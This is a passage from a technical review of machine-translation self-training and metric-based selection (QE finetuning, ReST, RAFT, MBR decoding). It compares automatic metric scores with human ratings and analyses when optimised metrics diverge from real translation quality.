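| QE finetuning (passages) | 1.47 | 84.77 | 2.03 | 85.81 |

In both translation directions, the model trained on BLEURT-selected translations scored better on MetricX than the model trained on MetricX-selected ones. If the models had mainly overfit their selection metric, the MetricX-trained model should have scored best. The two datasets also differ in text length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the metric, but the gain evidently wasn't limited to the metric used for selection.

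Finetuning could have helped PaLM-2 even without selection, and no version was finetuned on its own greedy output to rule this out. A separate translation model with 602 million parameters was finetuned both on PaLM-2's greedy translations and on selected ones, with the same mix of sentences and passages. Its English–German COMET22 score was 81.49 with the greedy translations and 82.52 with the selected ones.

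The ranking reversed when the small model learned to translate from scratch using only this dataset. It scored 81.67 with greedy translations and 79.68 with selected ones, and the greedy version scored better even on MetricX. After reading examples, Finkelstein, Vilar and Freitag suggest that the selected translations are freer and therefore harder to learn. Consistent with this, a model trained first on greedy translations and then on selected ones did better than one trained in the opposite order. A model probably has to translate competently before it can learn from the better choices in the selected translations.

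All of these results come from automatic metrics. The lack of human evaluation matters more here than for a small model, because people rated translations picked by a single metric no better than Gemini's greedy output, and sometimes worse.

### Human ratings of ReST

Gulcehre and colleagues did run a human evaluation of ReST, which keeps every sample above a rising score threshold. They used a reference-free version of MetricX as the reward and tested German–English, Chinese–English and English–Chinese. The reward rose with every Improve step in all three directions. For German–English, a second Grow step, with new samples from the improved model, raised the reward further, from 77.8 to 83.1.

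Human raters saw a source sentence with two translations, one from the original model and one from a ReST model, and scored each from 0 to 6. They significantly preferred every version of ReST to the original model. But the versions with the largest gains in reward did not have the largest gains in human ratings. Raters scored one Grow step highest, even though a second raised the reward further.

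The trained model is better than the original, but its score is an unreliable measure of the improvement. The change from one Grow step to two is closer to divergence, since the reward rose and the human ratings did not. A study that rated only the final model against the original would have missed this, as with the sampling temperatures in the MBR experiments.

Gulcehre and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the reward model, which they believe becomes less accurate as the translations move away from those of the original model. When they tested it beforehand on sentences with shuffled or repeated parts, repeating a sentence sometimes raised its reward. The reward model's scores were also much more erratic for translations that people rated 3 or lower, probably because it was trained mostly on good translations. A variant of ReST that penalized moving away from the original model got high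 human ratings, though plain finetuning got a higher reward.

ReST's second Grow step raised the reward, whereas the selection metric fell in the second round of QE finetuning. ReST had far more data for a second round because it drew 100 samples for each of about 160,000 German sentences, kept many of them, and also trained on human translations. That may be why the reward kept rising long enough for human ratings to diverge from it.

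### Later studies with human ratings

Few researchers have repeated these tests with human raters. *Pearmut* (2026), a paper on making human evaluation of translation easier, classified 108 translation papers from three major 2025 conferences. Of these, 26 included human evaluation, 55 lacked it, and the other 27 didn't need it.

*Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization* (Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues, 2024) tests a method close to self-training and includes human ratings of the results. In each of five rounds, a multilingual model with 500 million parameters translated 8,000 English sentences 65 times each, and CometKiwi picked the best version. The model then learned to prefer that version to a lower-scoring one, which is preference training rather than plain finetuning. Professionals rated 100 segments in each of two languages.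 The MQM error score fell from 6.26 to 5.22 for Japanese and from 6.40 to 5.03 for Lithuanian, both significant improvements.

Neither Japanese nor Lithuanian was among the five languages used in this training, so the model can't have made these gains by learning particular phrases in them that CometKiwi overrates. It could still have learned general habits, such as leaving less out. Uhlig and colleagues also finetuned a version on the winning translations alone, which is essentially RAFT, but they evaluated it only with automatic metrics.

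Finetuning on another model's selected output worked less well in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (Wu, Lei and Monz, 2025). They sampled 16 GPT-4o-mini translations of each of 2,009 English sentences for every target language and kept those that the largest CometKiwi model scored highest. They then finetuned TowerInstruct-Mistral-7B, a language model specialised in translation, on the selected translations. Averaged over German, Spanish, Russian, Chinese and French, its score on a smaller CometKiwi model rose from 70.0 to 70.5, while its xCOMET score fell from 85.7 to 85.5. GPT-4o-mini scored lower than TowerInstruct on both metrics in all five languages, so TowerInstruct could learn little from it except what CometKiwi scores highly.

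The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* has the widest human evaluation, with MQM ratings for ten language pairs. TranslateGemma was finetuned on Gemini translations that MetricX picked, and trained with reinforcement learning in which MetricX was one of the rewards. The table compares the 27-billion-parameter model with the original Gemma 3 model of that size, for the seven language pairs with both MQM and MetricX scores. MetricX predicts MQM error points, so the two scores should change by similar amounts, although they come from different test texts.

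| From English into | MetricX before | MetricX after | MQM before | MQM after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.63 | 1.19 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Italian | 2.60 | 1.88 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Chinese | 2.47 | 1.86 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Korean | 3.43 | 2.81 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Serbian | 3.75 | 2.78 | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| Marathi | 4.11 | 3.17 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Swahili | 5.92 | 4.45 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

The translators also found an improvement in six of the seven languages, and in most of those it was at least as large as MetricX suggested. In German, the MetricX error score fell by more than a quarter, but the human error score hardly changed. Gemma 3 already made few errors when translating into German, so there may have been little left to fix, but it was almost as good in Italian, where the translators did find an improvement.

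Of the three pairs without published MetricX scores, Czech–Ukrainian improved from 6.3 to 5.3, Czech–German stayed level, and Japanese–English got worse, from 11.6 to 13.4. According to the translators' error categories, the decline came from mistranslated names, while other kinds of error became rarer. The 2020 COMET was also poor at detecting errors in names, so a metric that penalises wrong names too lightly could have caused the decline, though the teacher's own mistakes may have caused it instead.

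## What happens when the trained model's output is selected by a metric again?

A finetuned model normally translates with beam search or greedy decoding, but a developer with enough computing power can instead draw many samples from it and pick among them with a metric. If the same metric picked the training examples, its errors influence the output through both training and selection.

### Two rounds of selection in theory

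Suppose that a model learned its training examples perfectly, so that each of its samples is like the best of n samples from the original model. As before, let u be the share of the original model's probability that lies below a given output when outputs are ranked by score. The best of n original samples falls below that output with probability uⁿ. If the metric then picks the best of m samples from the trained model, that pick falls below with probability

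(uⁿ)ᵐ = uⁿᵐ

This is the probability for the best of n × m original samples. Two rounds with 256 candidates are therefore equivalent to one round with 65,536, and the KL distance from the original model grows from 4.5 to 10.1. In the earlier example with one broken translation per 1,000 samples, selection from 256 candidates picked a broken one for 23% of sentences. A model that learned to reproduce these selections perfectly would produce broken translations in 23% of its samples, and a second selection with the same metric would pick a broken one almost every time. Using a different metric that detects the fault for the second selection would remove nearly all the broken translations.

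Real models learn only part of what selection adds, so the effect should be smaller in practice. Like the KL formula, this one doesn't cover MBR decoding, where the finetuned model's samples also serve as the references. If the model has learned a pattern from its training examples, the pattern also appears in the references, and candidates that share it score better.

### Every combination of training and decoding

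Finkelstein and colleagues translated the same test texts with six of their English–German models, using five decoding methods for each. As in the previous section, phase 1 is self-training on a small set of news sentences, phase 2 is self-training on the larger web set, and phase 3 is training on PaLM-2's translations. The models from phases 2 and 3 started from the reference-finetuned model. The table gives COMET20 scores. Bold marks the method they also used to pick the model's training examples.

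| Model | Beam search | Greedy | One random sample | QE reranking | MBR decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QE-finetuned, phase 1 | 59.63 | 59.58 | 55.91 | **60.13** | 60.32 |
| MBR-finetuned, phase 1 | 58.02 | 57.61 | 57.69 | 60.03 | **55.21** |
| QE-finetuned, phase 2 | 61.11 | 61.19 | 57.14 | **60.92** | 61.15 |
| MBR-finetuned, phase 2 | 61.49 | 60.93 | 57.80 | 61.62 | **59.35** |
| QE-finetuned, phase 3 | 62.35 | 62.52 | 56.22 | **60.56** | 61.76 |
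| MBR-finetuned, phase 3 | 63.62 | 62.65 | 58.92 | 63.05 | **62.30** |

All six models scored lower when the method that selected their training data also selected their final output than when the other method did. The gap was widest for the MBR-finetuned model of phase 1. MBR decoding lowered its score from 58.02 with beam search to 55.21, below that of a single random sample (57.69), while QE reranking raised it to 60.03. For the QE-finetuned model of phase 1, the two methods scored almost the same. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that using one method for both the training data and the final output causes overfitting to that method's metric.

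But switching doesn't always help. In phase 3, greedy decoding beat both kinds of selection for the QE-finetuned model, and beam search beat both for the MBR-finetuned model. Greedy decoding was also slightly ahead for the QE-finetuned model in phase 2.

One of the two methods might simply be better than the other. To remove that effect, let C(i, j) be the score of a model trained with method i and decoded with method j. The average cost of repetition is

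R = ½ × [C(QE, MBR) + C(MBR, QE) − C(QE, QE) − C(MBR, MBR)]

If QE reranking always adds two points at inference, it adds them once to the switched pairs and once to the repeated pairs, so the additions cancel. A fixed advantage in training cancels in the same way. R is 2.5 points in phase 1, 1.25 in phase 2 and just under 1.0 in phase 3.

Some of the six differences may be due to chance. The paper gives no significance tests for them, but in its main results on the same texts, gains of 1.40 points or more over a starting model were significant and gains of 0.66 or less were not. By that rough standard, only the differences of 4.82 points in phase 1 and 2.27 points in phase 2 are clearly real. Both are for models MBR-finetuned on their own output.

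### Did the models overfit their selection metrics?

Finkelstein and colleagues report only COMET20 for these combinations, so we can't see whether scores on the selection metrics rose. Nobody rated the outputs either. The case for overfitting therefore depends on whether it explains the COMET20 scores better than other explanations do.

COMET20 shares human ratings with BLEURT, which should bias it in favour of MBR decoding. That bias can't explain the fall after repeated MBR decoding, but it could account for MBR decoding's tiny lead on the QE-finetuned models of phases 1 and 2 (0.19 and 0.23 points).

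Another possible explanation is that finetuning makes a model's samples more alike, which leaves a second selection less to choose from. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues found evidence that variety matters. A model's uncertainty about each next word (its entropy) during greedy decoding had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.69 with a sentence's total gain from MBR decoding, and 0.35 to 0.43 with its gain from QE reranking. The best predictor of how much MBR decoding would gain from doubling the pool was generally how much the candidates differed in meaning. But these comparisons are between sentences and don't show how finetuning changes a model.

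The base model is a useful comparison because its training data wasn't selected using a metric. The table shows how much each model's COMET20 score changes relative to its own beam search.

| Model | QE reranking | MBR decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | +1.42 | +1.56 |
| QE-finetuned, phase 1 | +0.50 | +0.69 |
| MBR-finetuned, phase 1 | +2.01 | −2.81 |

After QE finetuning, the gains from the two methods shrank by almost the same amount, 0.92 and 0.87 points. We would expect this if the candidates had become more alike, or if the easiest errors were already gone. The similar drops are not evidence that using MetricX-QE again reduced the gain any further.

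After MBR finetuning, by contrast, QE reranking gained more than before and MBR decoding became harmful. The two methods chose translations almost five points apart, so less variety among the candidates can't explain this. If the candidates were nearly the same, either method would return something close to an average sample. For some reason, using MBR decoding with BLEURT twice seems to have selected translations that score badly on COMET20.

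The comparison with a random sample is less certain. The other five models scored 3.7 to 6.1 points lower with one sample than with beam search, but this model scored only 0.3 lower. Its sampling score is therefore suspiciously high, and MBR decoding might not have fallen below a more typical one. MBR decoding's drop from beam search doesn't depend on the sampling score.

Using the same metric twice isn't needed to explain why QE reranking did poorly in phase 3. As the previous section showed, QE reranking also lowered the COMET20 score of PaLM-2, which had been finetuned on human translations. MBR decoding led QE reranking by 2.90 points with PaLM-2 but by only 1.20 with the QE-finetuned student, so there is no sign of extra harm from using the metric twice.

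The strongest evidence that repeating the selection does harm therefore comes from MBR decoding. But the team used BLEURT only for MBR decoding and MetricX-QE only for QE reranking, so the results can't separate the effect of the metric from that of the method. The harm could come from overfitting to BLEURT's errors, or from comparing the model's samples with each other a second time, whatever the metric.

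### Changing the metric but not the method

Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, changed the metric used in training while keeping the inference method fixed. They trained T5-Large, an open language model, by reinforcement learning. Either COMET or COMET-QE scored each translation, and training used the score as a reward, making high-scoring translations more probable. At inference, they used ordinary decoding or selected from 100 candidates.

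The table gives scores on BLEURT, which was not used for the selection. All MBR decoding uses COMET, so only the column "MBR, COMET reward" uses the same metric twice. WMT and IWSLT are two sources of test data.

| Dataset | Ordinary, no reward | Ordinary, COMET reward | Ordinary, COMET-QE reward | MBR, no reward | MBR, COMET reward | MBR, COMET-QE reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT English–German | 75.9 | 75.7 | 75.9 | 76.5 | 76.9 | 77.2 |
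| WMT English–French | 68.1 | 67.6 | 68.1 | 69.8 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| IWSLT English–German | 74.8 | 74.4 | 74.7 | 75.6 | 74.9 | 75.4 |
| IWSLT English–French | 73.3 | 72.8 | 72.9 | 75.0 | 73.6 | 74.0 |

With MBR decoding, the models trained with COMET-QE as the reward beat those trained with COMET on all four datasets, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. But they were already ahead by 0.1 to 0.5 points with ordinary decoding, so using the same metric in training and decoding could explain only 0.1 to 0.3 points of the gap. COMET and COMET-QE are also similar, so switching to a less similar metric might have made more difference.

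Overfitting to COMET probably doesn't explain even this small disadvantage. A model that had overfitted to COMET should get an especially high COMET score when COMET is also used to select its output. But on all four datasets, the models trained with COMET as the reward scored lower on COMET after MBR decoding than those trained with COMET-QE (84.4 against 84.9 on WMT English–French, for example).

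Using COMET-QE both as the training reward and to select outputs had a similar result. The translations selected from the trained model's samples scored lower on COMET-QE than those selected from the samples of a model without this training. The score fell from 53.8 to 53.2 and from 39.1 to 36.1 on the WMT datasets, and from 50.0 to 48.7 and from 38.3 to 36.0 on the IWSLT datasets.

Less varied candidates could explain this. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose training raises the average candidate's score by 1 point but cuts the standard deviation from 2 points to 1.4. The best candidate's score then falls from 5.0 points above the original average to 4.5.

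A narrower pool may also limit the damage from selection. For WMT English–French, COMET-QE reranking cut BLEU from 35.6 to 30.0, a sign that it picked unusual wording. After training on COMET-QE rewards, the same reranking gave a BLEU of 32.6 and a BLEURT of 67.6, compared with a BLEURT of 66.2 without the training. On the IWSLT datasets, however, adding the training lowered BLEURT slightly.

### Filtering the training data with the same metric

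A developer can also use a metric to choose among existing human translations before training. This shows whether the metric is still useful at inference after being used to select the training data, although it isn't self-training.

In *Quality-Aware Translation Models*, Tomani, Vilar and colleagues (2023) trained one English–German model on 295.8 million sentence pairs and another on the half that MetricX-QE scored highest. They used COMET22 as the held-out metric.

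| Training data | Ordinary decoding | Reranking with MetricX-QE | MBR decoding with BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 85.8 | 86.9 | 86.8 |
| Best half according to MetricX-QE | 87.0 | 86.9 | 87.4 |

Without filtering, reranking with MetricX-QE and MBR decoding with BLEURT each helped by about a point. After filtering with MetricX-QE, reranking with the same metric no longer helped, while MBR decoding still added 0.4 points. Reranking did raise the filtered model's MetricX score from 81.8 to 83.7. This suggests overfitting, but no human rated the filtered models.

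Ramos and colleagues found a similar pattern. They filtered the WMT training data with COMET-QE, keeping 500,000 of 4.5 million English–German pairs, but left the smaller IWSLT datasets unfiltered. Reranking with COMET-QE then raised BLEURT by 0.8 and 0.7 points on the two unfiltered datasets. On the filtered ones, it left the score unchanged for German and lowered it by 1.9 points for French. MBR decoding with COMET helped about equally on the filtered and unfiltered datasets. However, the datasets differ in other ways, and both studies compared QE reranking with MBR decoding that used a different metric.

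### Human ratings of quality-aware models

Tomani and colleagues also built models that learn from the metric's scores without discarding any data. They sorted all the training pairs into ten equally large groups by MetricX-QE score and added the group's number to each pair as a label. They tried two versions:

- The prompted model sees the label next to the source text. At inference, the user supplies the highest label, which asks for a translation like those that MetricX-QE scored best.
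- The self-scoring model produces the label after its translation. It can therefore rank its own samples without running MetricX-QE.

Professional raters then judged translations by several combinations of training and selection. MetricX scores in this table are better when higher.

| Model and selection | MetricX | COMET22 | MQM (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no selection | 80.2 | 85.8 | 1.81 |
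| Ordinary model, reranking with MetricX-QE | 83.3 | 86.9 | 1.50 |
| Ordinary model, MBR with BLEURT | 82.5 | 86.8 | 1.41 |
| Prompted model, no selection | 82.3 | 87.1 | 1.43 |
| Prompted model, MBR with BLEURT | 83.5 | 87.4 | 1.36 |
| Self-scoring model, reranking by its own labels | 82.0 | 86.5 | 2.07 |
| Self-scoring model, shortlist by its own labels, then MBR with BLEURT | 83.4 | 87.5 | 1.45 |

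Using MetricX-QE in training and BLEURT at inference gave the lowest error score. But the two steps seem to fix many of the same errors, since prompting alone lowered the error score by 0.38 points and MBR decoding alone by 0.40, while both together lowered it by only 0.45. The raters didn't judge the prompted model with MetricX-QE reranking, so we can't tell whether using that metric twice would have been worse.

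The self-scoring model comes closest to testing this, because it learned to imitate MetricX-QE and then used its own quality labels to pick from 1,024 samples. Its MetricX and COMET22 scores were both higher than the ordinary model's, but so was its error score from raters (2.07 against 1.81, an increase that the paper doesn't mark as significant). Using the labels only to narrow the pool to 50 candidates, then choosing among them with BLEURT, gave an error score of 1.45.

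This fits the idea that a different metric can detect errors that the training metric misses. But the model's labels were also poor measures of quality in general. Their correlation with human ratings of single segments was 0.41, compared with 0.63 for MetricX-QE. Ranking 1,024 samples by such weak labels could do harm even if the model had never learned from MetricX-QE.

Wu and colleagues later developed a related method for language models. They train a model to give higher probabilities to translations with higher quality scores, so ordinary decoding favours translations that score well. Selecting outputs with the same metric would again use it twice, once in training and once in selection.

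### Systems that select at both stages

Recent competition entries combine training on quality preferences with selection at inference. *Marco Large Translation Model at WMT2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an Alibaba system that used preference training and then MBR decoding, together with a check on how the words of the source and translation line up. In the official human evaluation, it came first in five of its 13 language pairs among systems that followed the competition's limits on size and data. A system that uses selection at both stages can therefore do well, but these rankings compare whole systems and can't show what the final selection added.

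The competition organisers' report, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), warns that its metric-based ranking may favour entries that used QE reranking or MBR decoding. It says the human ranking will replace the metric-based one.

In *Quality-Aware Decoding*, Koneru, Huck and colleagues (2025) tested two selection steps at inference, without training the translation model on metric-selected output. They trained a QE model on human error annotations to score unfinished translations, and used it to guide beam search. For English–German, this raised the xCOMET-XXL score from 86.93 to 88.95. Reranking the finished translations with a different QE metric raised it only to 89.08. The same reranking had added 0.86 points to unguided beam search, though with 25 candidates instead of 5. The reranking metric was a smaller version of xCOMET-XXL, so even the last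 0.13 points may overstate the improvement.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To find out whether using one metric twice causes overfitting, researchers would need to vary the metric while keeping the method the same. They could do this with two QE metrics, A and B:

1. Sample one pool of candidates per source sentence from a base model. A pool of 32 may be enough, given the earlier results on pool size.
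2. Finetune three copies of the model: one on A's picks, one on B's picks and one on random candidates from the same pools.
3. Sample new translations from each copy, and choose among them with A, with B and at random. Translate with beam search as well.
4. Have professionals rate the outputs with MQM, with one rater judging all versions of a sentence.

Metrics A and B should be trained on ratings of different systems by different people, because if both fail to detect the same errors, switching between them would appear useless. Repeating the finetuning several times would show how much the results vary from run to run.

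The possible explanations predict different results for the model trained on A's picks. The table compares selection with a random sample from that model.

| Explanation | A's score when A selects | Human-judged quality when A selects | Human-judged quality when B selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to A | Rises clearly | Hardly improves, or falls | Improves |
| Training has already fixed what A can detect | Rises a little | Improves a little | Improves |
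| The candidates have become too alike | Rises a little | Improves a little | Improves a little |

The formula for R also gives the average loss from repetition when human-judged quality replaces COMET20. Suppose that MQM scores for single segments have a standard deviation of 4 points and vary independently between systems. The standard error of R is then 4 / √n, where n is the number of segments. This is 0.2 with 400 segments, which is too large to reliably detect a loss of 0.3 points, and 0.1 with 1,600.

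A further version could test the method separately from the metric. MetricX-24 works with or without a reference, so researchers could use it for both QE reranking and MBR decoding, in training and at inference. Pombal and colleagues have already compared several metrics within one method, applying MBR decoding with COMET-22, BLEURT, chrF and BLEU to pools of 20 candidates from Tower-v2, a language model specialised in translation. Researchers could extend that comparison to training by finetuning a copy of the model on the translations selected with each metric, then repeating the selection.

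## When does the score keep rising while the translations get worse?

The clearest cases of a rising score and falling quality come from RAFT, which repeats selection and training over many rounds.

### Twelve runs of RAFT

He et al. began with LLaMA-2-7B, a language model trained mainly on English, and NLLB-200-1.3B, a translation model for 200 languages. They trained a "high-resource" version of each on 2 million sentence pairs in English–German and English–Chinese, and a "low-resource" version on 200,000 pairs in English–Ukrainian and Ukrainian–Czech. Each version translated its two language pairs in both directions, so it had four tasks.

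They then trained each version once with each of three QE metrics, for 12 runs in total. COMET-QE-DA was trained on direct assessments, COMET-QE-MQM was also trained on MQM ratings, and UniTE-MUP came from another team. Each round used eight candidates per sentence, and BLEURT was the main held-out metric.

When COMET-QE-DA was the reward, it rose while BLEURT fell in three of the four settings. In two of them, BLEURT improved before declining, and in the third and worst, it declined from the start. The table gives the average BLEURT score on the test texts.

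| Starting model | Before RAFT | COMET-QE-DA | COMET-QE-MQM | UniTE-MUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, high-resource | 67.6 | 69.7 | 70.5 | 69.4 |
| NLLB, high-resource | 61.2 | 61.7 | 68.9 | 61.0 |
| LLaMA-2, low-resource | 58.6 | 69.6 | 61.5 | 68.6 |
| NLLB, low-resource | 59.4 | 41.4 | 51.9 | 39.4 |

For each model, He and colleagues tested the saved version that did best on a development set, so most of these results look better than the training curves. A model that improved for five rounds and then declined could still show a gain.

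Low-resource NLLB got much worse when trained with any of the three metrics. Training with COMET-QE-DA lowered its BLEURT score by 18.0 points but raised its average COMET-22 score by 2.4. He and colleagues read the output and found serious problems with text in the wrong language. English–Ukrainian improved slightly, from 70.2 to 72.5, but the other three directions dropped to between 29.7 and 33.2.

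For Czech–Ukrainian, two learned metrics moved in opposite directions, with COMET-22 rising from 57.3 to 73.8 and BLEURT falling from 43.4 to 30.1. The chrF score, which compares character sequences, also fell, from 25.7 to 10.3, which supports BLEURT. He et al. suspect that COMET-22 overlooks the same wrong-language errors as COMET-QE because the two metrics are so similar.

Nobody rated these translations, so there is no MQM figure for the loss of quality. But a translation in the wrong language is useless to the reader, so it seems safe to call this divergence.

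Low-resource LLaMA-2 gained 11.0 BLEURT points with the same metric and languages as NLLB, and it started from almost the same average score. A flawed metric is therefore not enough to cause a collapse.

### How a rare fault becomes common

One of the source texts was a Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky. COMET-QE-DA gave a correct English translation a score of 2.84. It gave 5.60 to a version that went on to list five invented rules, such as not drinking alone, and 4.58 to a translation into German. Repeated selection can spread such faults through the model's output:

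1. The model occasionally adds invented text or writes in the wrong language.
2. The metric scores this candidate above the correct ones, so it becomes the training target.
3. Training makes the same fault more likely, including in translations of other sentences.
4. In the next round more pools contain a faulty candidate, so more of the targets are faulty.

Let p be the share of faulty translations among the model's samples. While p is small, a pool of eight contains a faulty one with a probability of about 8p. If the metric ranks it first in a fraction w of those pools, the faulty share of the new training targets is about

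8 × w × p

This is larger than p whenever w is above 1/8, so the fault can become more common even if the metric ranks a correct translation first most of the time. If it ranks the faulty candidate first in a quarter of such pools, the fault is twice as common in the targets as in the samples.

One round of training doesn't make a model fully match its targets. Suppose each round closes a tenth of the gap between the model's output and its targets, 0.1% of the model's translations are faulty at the start, and the metric always ranks a faulty translation first.

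| Rounds completed | Faulty share of the model's translations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 15 | 44% |
| 20 | 67% |

After five rounds, someone who read 50 translations would have about an even chance of seeing no faults. He et al. observed a similar delay, in which translations of the wrong length or in the wrong language could stay rare through the early and middle rounds and then surge.

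Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse this loop for generative models in general. In their version a user picks one of K outputs, with a probability proportional to eʳ, where r is the output's reward. One round then multiplies the probability of any output by less than K, and the average of eʳ rises by at least

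(K − 1)/K × var(eʳ) / eʳ*

where r* is the highest reward among the outputs that the initial model can produce. Progress is therefore fastest while the rewards still vary a lot. As in the limit that Dong and colleagues describe for RAFT, the model ends up producing only outputs with the highest reward. The relative frequencies of these outputs are the same as at the start. The proof assumes that the model learns each round's selection perfectly, and the experiments used artificial data and small images, not translations.

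Ferbach and colleagues also prove that adding a fixed share of real data in every round keeps the model within a limited distance of that data. How much this helps depends on the share. In the example above, if half of the training data in each round consists of human translations without the fault, the fault still spreads until about half of the model's output is faulty. It dies out only if the selected translations make up less than one eighth of the data, because selecting from eight candidates can make the fault up to eight times as common.

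### Rejecting candidates before selection

As a remedy, He and colleagues propose RAFT+, which removes obviously faulty candidates before using the metric to choose among the rest. It uses a language identifier to reject output in the wrong language, and it also rejects translations that are too long or too short for their source. The permitted range covers only the most common half of the length ratios in the original training pairs, so the length check would reject about half of those pairs too.

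The table gives BLEURT scores after training with these checks. The difference from RAFT without them is in brackets.

| Starting model | COMET-QE-DA | COMET-QE-MQM | UniTE-MUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, high-resource | 70.3 (+0.6) | 70.9 (+0.4) | 70.1 (+0.7) |
| NLLB, high-resource | 63.1 (+1.4) | 69.4 (+0.5) | 60.5 (−0.5) |
| LLaMA-2, low-resource | 69.5 (−0.1) | 64.8 (+3.3) | 69.0 (+0.4) |
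| NLLB, low-resource | 65.9 (+24.5) | 65.6 (+13.7) | 65.8 (+26.4) |

With the checks, all three runs that had collapsed instead gained more than six points over the starting model. They made little difference where RAFT had already worked well. The reward grew more slowly with the checks, and in one setting it fell while BLEURT rose. Some of the reward in the unchecked runs had evidently come from faulty translations.

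The length and language checks did not help high-resource NLLB with UniTE-MUP, and the model ended below its starting score of 61.2. He et al. suspect other kinds of errors. A translation with invented content passes both checks if it has a normal length and is in the right language. Language identifiers are also unreliable for languages with very little written text.

The checks may also make translations slightly worse. In all six high-resource English–Chinese runs, BLEURT was 0.1 to 1.0 points lower with the checks than without them. The strict length rule may have rejected some good translations.

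Professional translators compared LLaMA-2's translations from before and after training with the checks. They judged the trained model's translation better or equally good in 92.5% of cases for English–Chinese and 87.3% for Chinese–English. The training therefore rarely made translations worse, but because these figures include ties, they don't show how often it improved them.

The translators saw no output from RAFT without the checks, from NLLB, or in the low-resource languages. The human study therefore supports the checks only in a setting where RAFT without them had also raised BLEURT. The evidence for the collapses comes from the BLEURT and chrF scores and the researchers' own reading of the output.

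### Two attempts to optimise BLEURT

Two earlier studies trained translation models directly for a high BLEURT score, using methods that compare candidate translations instead of imitating only the highest-scoring one. The studies reached opposite conclusions about whether this produces better translations.

Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, trained models to translate from German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English. For each sentence, they took ten candidates from beam search and trained the model to prefer the one with the highest BLEURT score over the one with the lowest. BLEURT rose for all four languages. BLEU hardly changed for Romanian and fell for the other three. For Japanese, it fell from 28.8 to 20.8.

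Crowd workers then compared the new translations with those of the original models for German, Russian and Japanese. A majority of three workers decided each of the 50 comparisons per language.

| Criterion | New model better | No difference | Original model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy (relevance of the meaning) | 24% | 54% | 22% |
| Fluency | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Coverage (nothing left out) | 23% | 60% | 17% |

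Shu and colleagues conclude that the training improved adequacy and coverage. But in about 150 comparisons, the retrained model led by only three sentences on adequacy and nine on coverage, and both leads could easily be due to chance. For Japanese, where the translations had changed most, the original model was slightly ahead on adequacy, by 29% to 26%. The result is still evidence against a collapse in translation quality, because even crowd workers would have noticed one.

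Shu and colleagues also examined 40 translations whose BLEURT scores had risen sharply while their BLEU scores had fallen. They judged 25 to be better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse, so a fall in BLEU does not prove that a translation has got worse.

*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* reports a much worse outcome for some languages. The researchers applied minimum risk training with BLEURT-20, a newer version of the metric, to six translation directions. The table shows how much three metrics had changed when BLEURT peaked. The COMET version they used can give negative scores, so its score can fall by more than 100%.

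| Direction | BLEURT (optimised) | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | +15% | −100% | −435% |
| English–Chinese | +29% | −97% | −349% |
| English–Finnish | +2% | −51% | −8% |
| German–English | +0.4% | −1% | +3% |
| Chinese–English | +2% | −7% | +12% |
| Finnish–English | +0.3% | −4% | +1% |

The English–German model learned to output a clumsy German passage praising a hotel's location and staff, which BLEURT scores highly whatever the reference is. The model produced exactly this passage for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and a version differing by one capital letter for another 386. BLEURT scored the passage at 0.90 even when the reference was just the letter "a".

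The model's training data contained many hotel reviews, which probably made such sentences easy for it to produce. The researchers suggest that BLEURT's failure to penalize them also stems from its training data. Here too, the error is clear without human ratings, because a hotel review is a bad translation of an unrelated sentence.

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, because both found that models translating into English did not collapse. BLEURT also rose very little for those models. In Shu and colleagues' experiments, it rose by 0.01 to 0.07 on a scale where individual translations have a standard deviation of 0.48. It rose substantially only when models translating into German and Chinese collapsed. But the studies used different versions of BLEURT and different training methods, so the direction of translation may not be the only reason only one study found a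 collapse.

### Which conditions lead to divergence?

Whether a language is low-resource is a poor guide to where the score and translation quality will diverge. A metric may be easier to exploit in languages that its training data covers poorly, but the evidence is mixed. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* offers the best comparison, because each pair of opposite directions shares its sentence pairs and training method. The collapses there affected German and Chinese, both high-resource languages, while Finnish suffered less. In the low-resource NLLB setting, translation from Ukrainian into English collapsed, while translation from English into Ukrainian improved. The high- and low-resource settings of He and colleagues also differed in the amount and source of their data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the languages.

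The evidence on weak starting models is also confounded. NLLB did worse than LLaMA-2, but it trained for 20 rounds instead of 10 and at ten times the learning rate. In the invented example above, the extra ten rounds alone would raise the faulty share from 14% to 67%.

He et al. compared starting models more carefully only in runs that had the checks in place. Larger versions of NLLB gained more than smaller ones. A 600-million-parameter model trained on 80 million sentence pairs, without NLLB's earlier training, did not benefit. This shows that a capable starting model improves more, but not that a weak one is more likely to diverge.

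Within single runs, where the model, metric and languages stay the same, BLEURT first rises and then falls over repeated rounds. But each round also adds new sentences and more training, so a fair test of the effect of repetition would compare ten rounds of 1,024 sentences with one round of 10,240. More rounds don't always make the metrics diverge. The second round of QE finetuning by Finkelstein and colleagues lowered the selection metric along with the others.

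The choice of metric mattered in otherwise identical runs. Low-resource NLLB lost 7.5 BLEURT points with COMET-QE-MQM and 20.0 with UniTE-MUP. In English–German, minimum risk training did not cause a collapse when COMET replaced BLEURT as the reward. Combining the two metrics also prevented the collapse, as did mixing in ordinary training on human translations.

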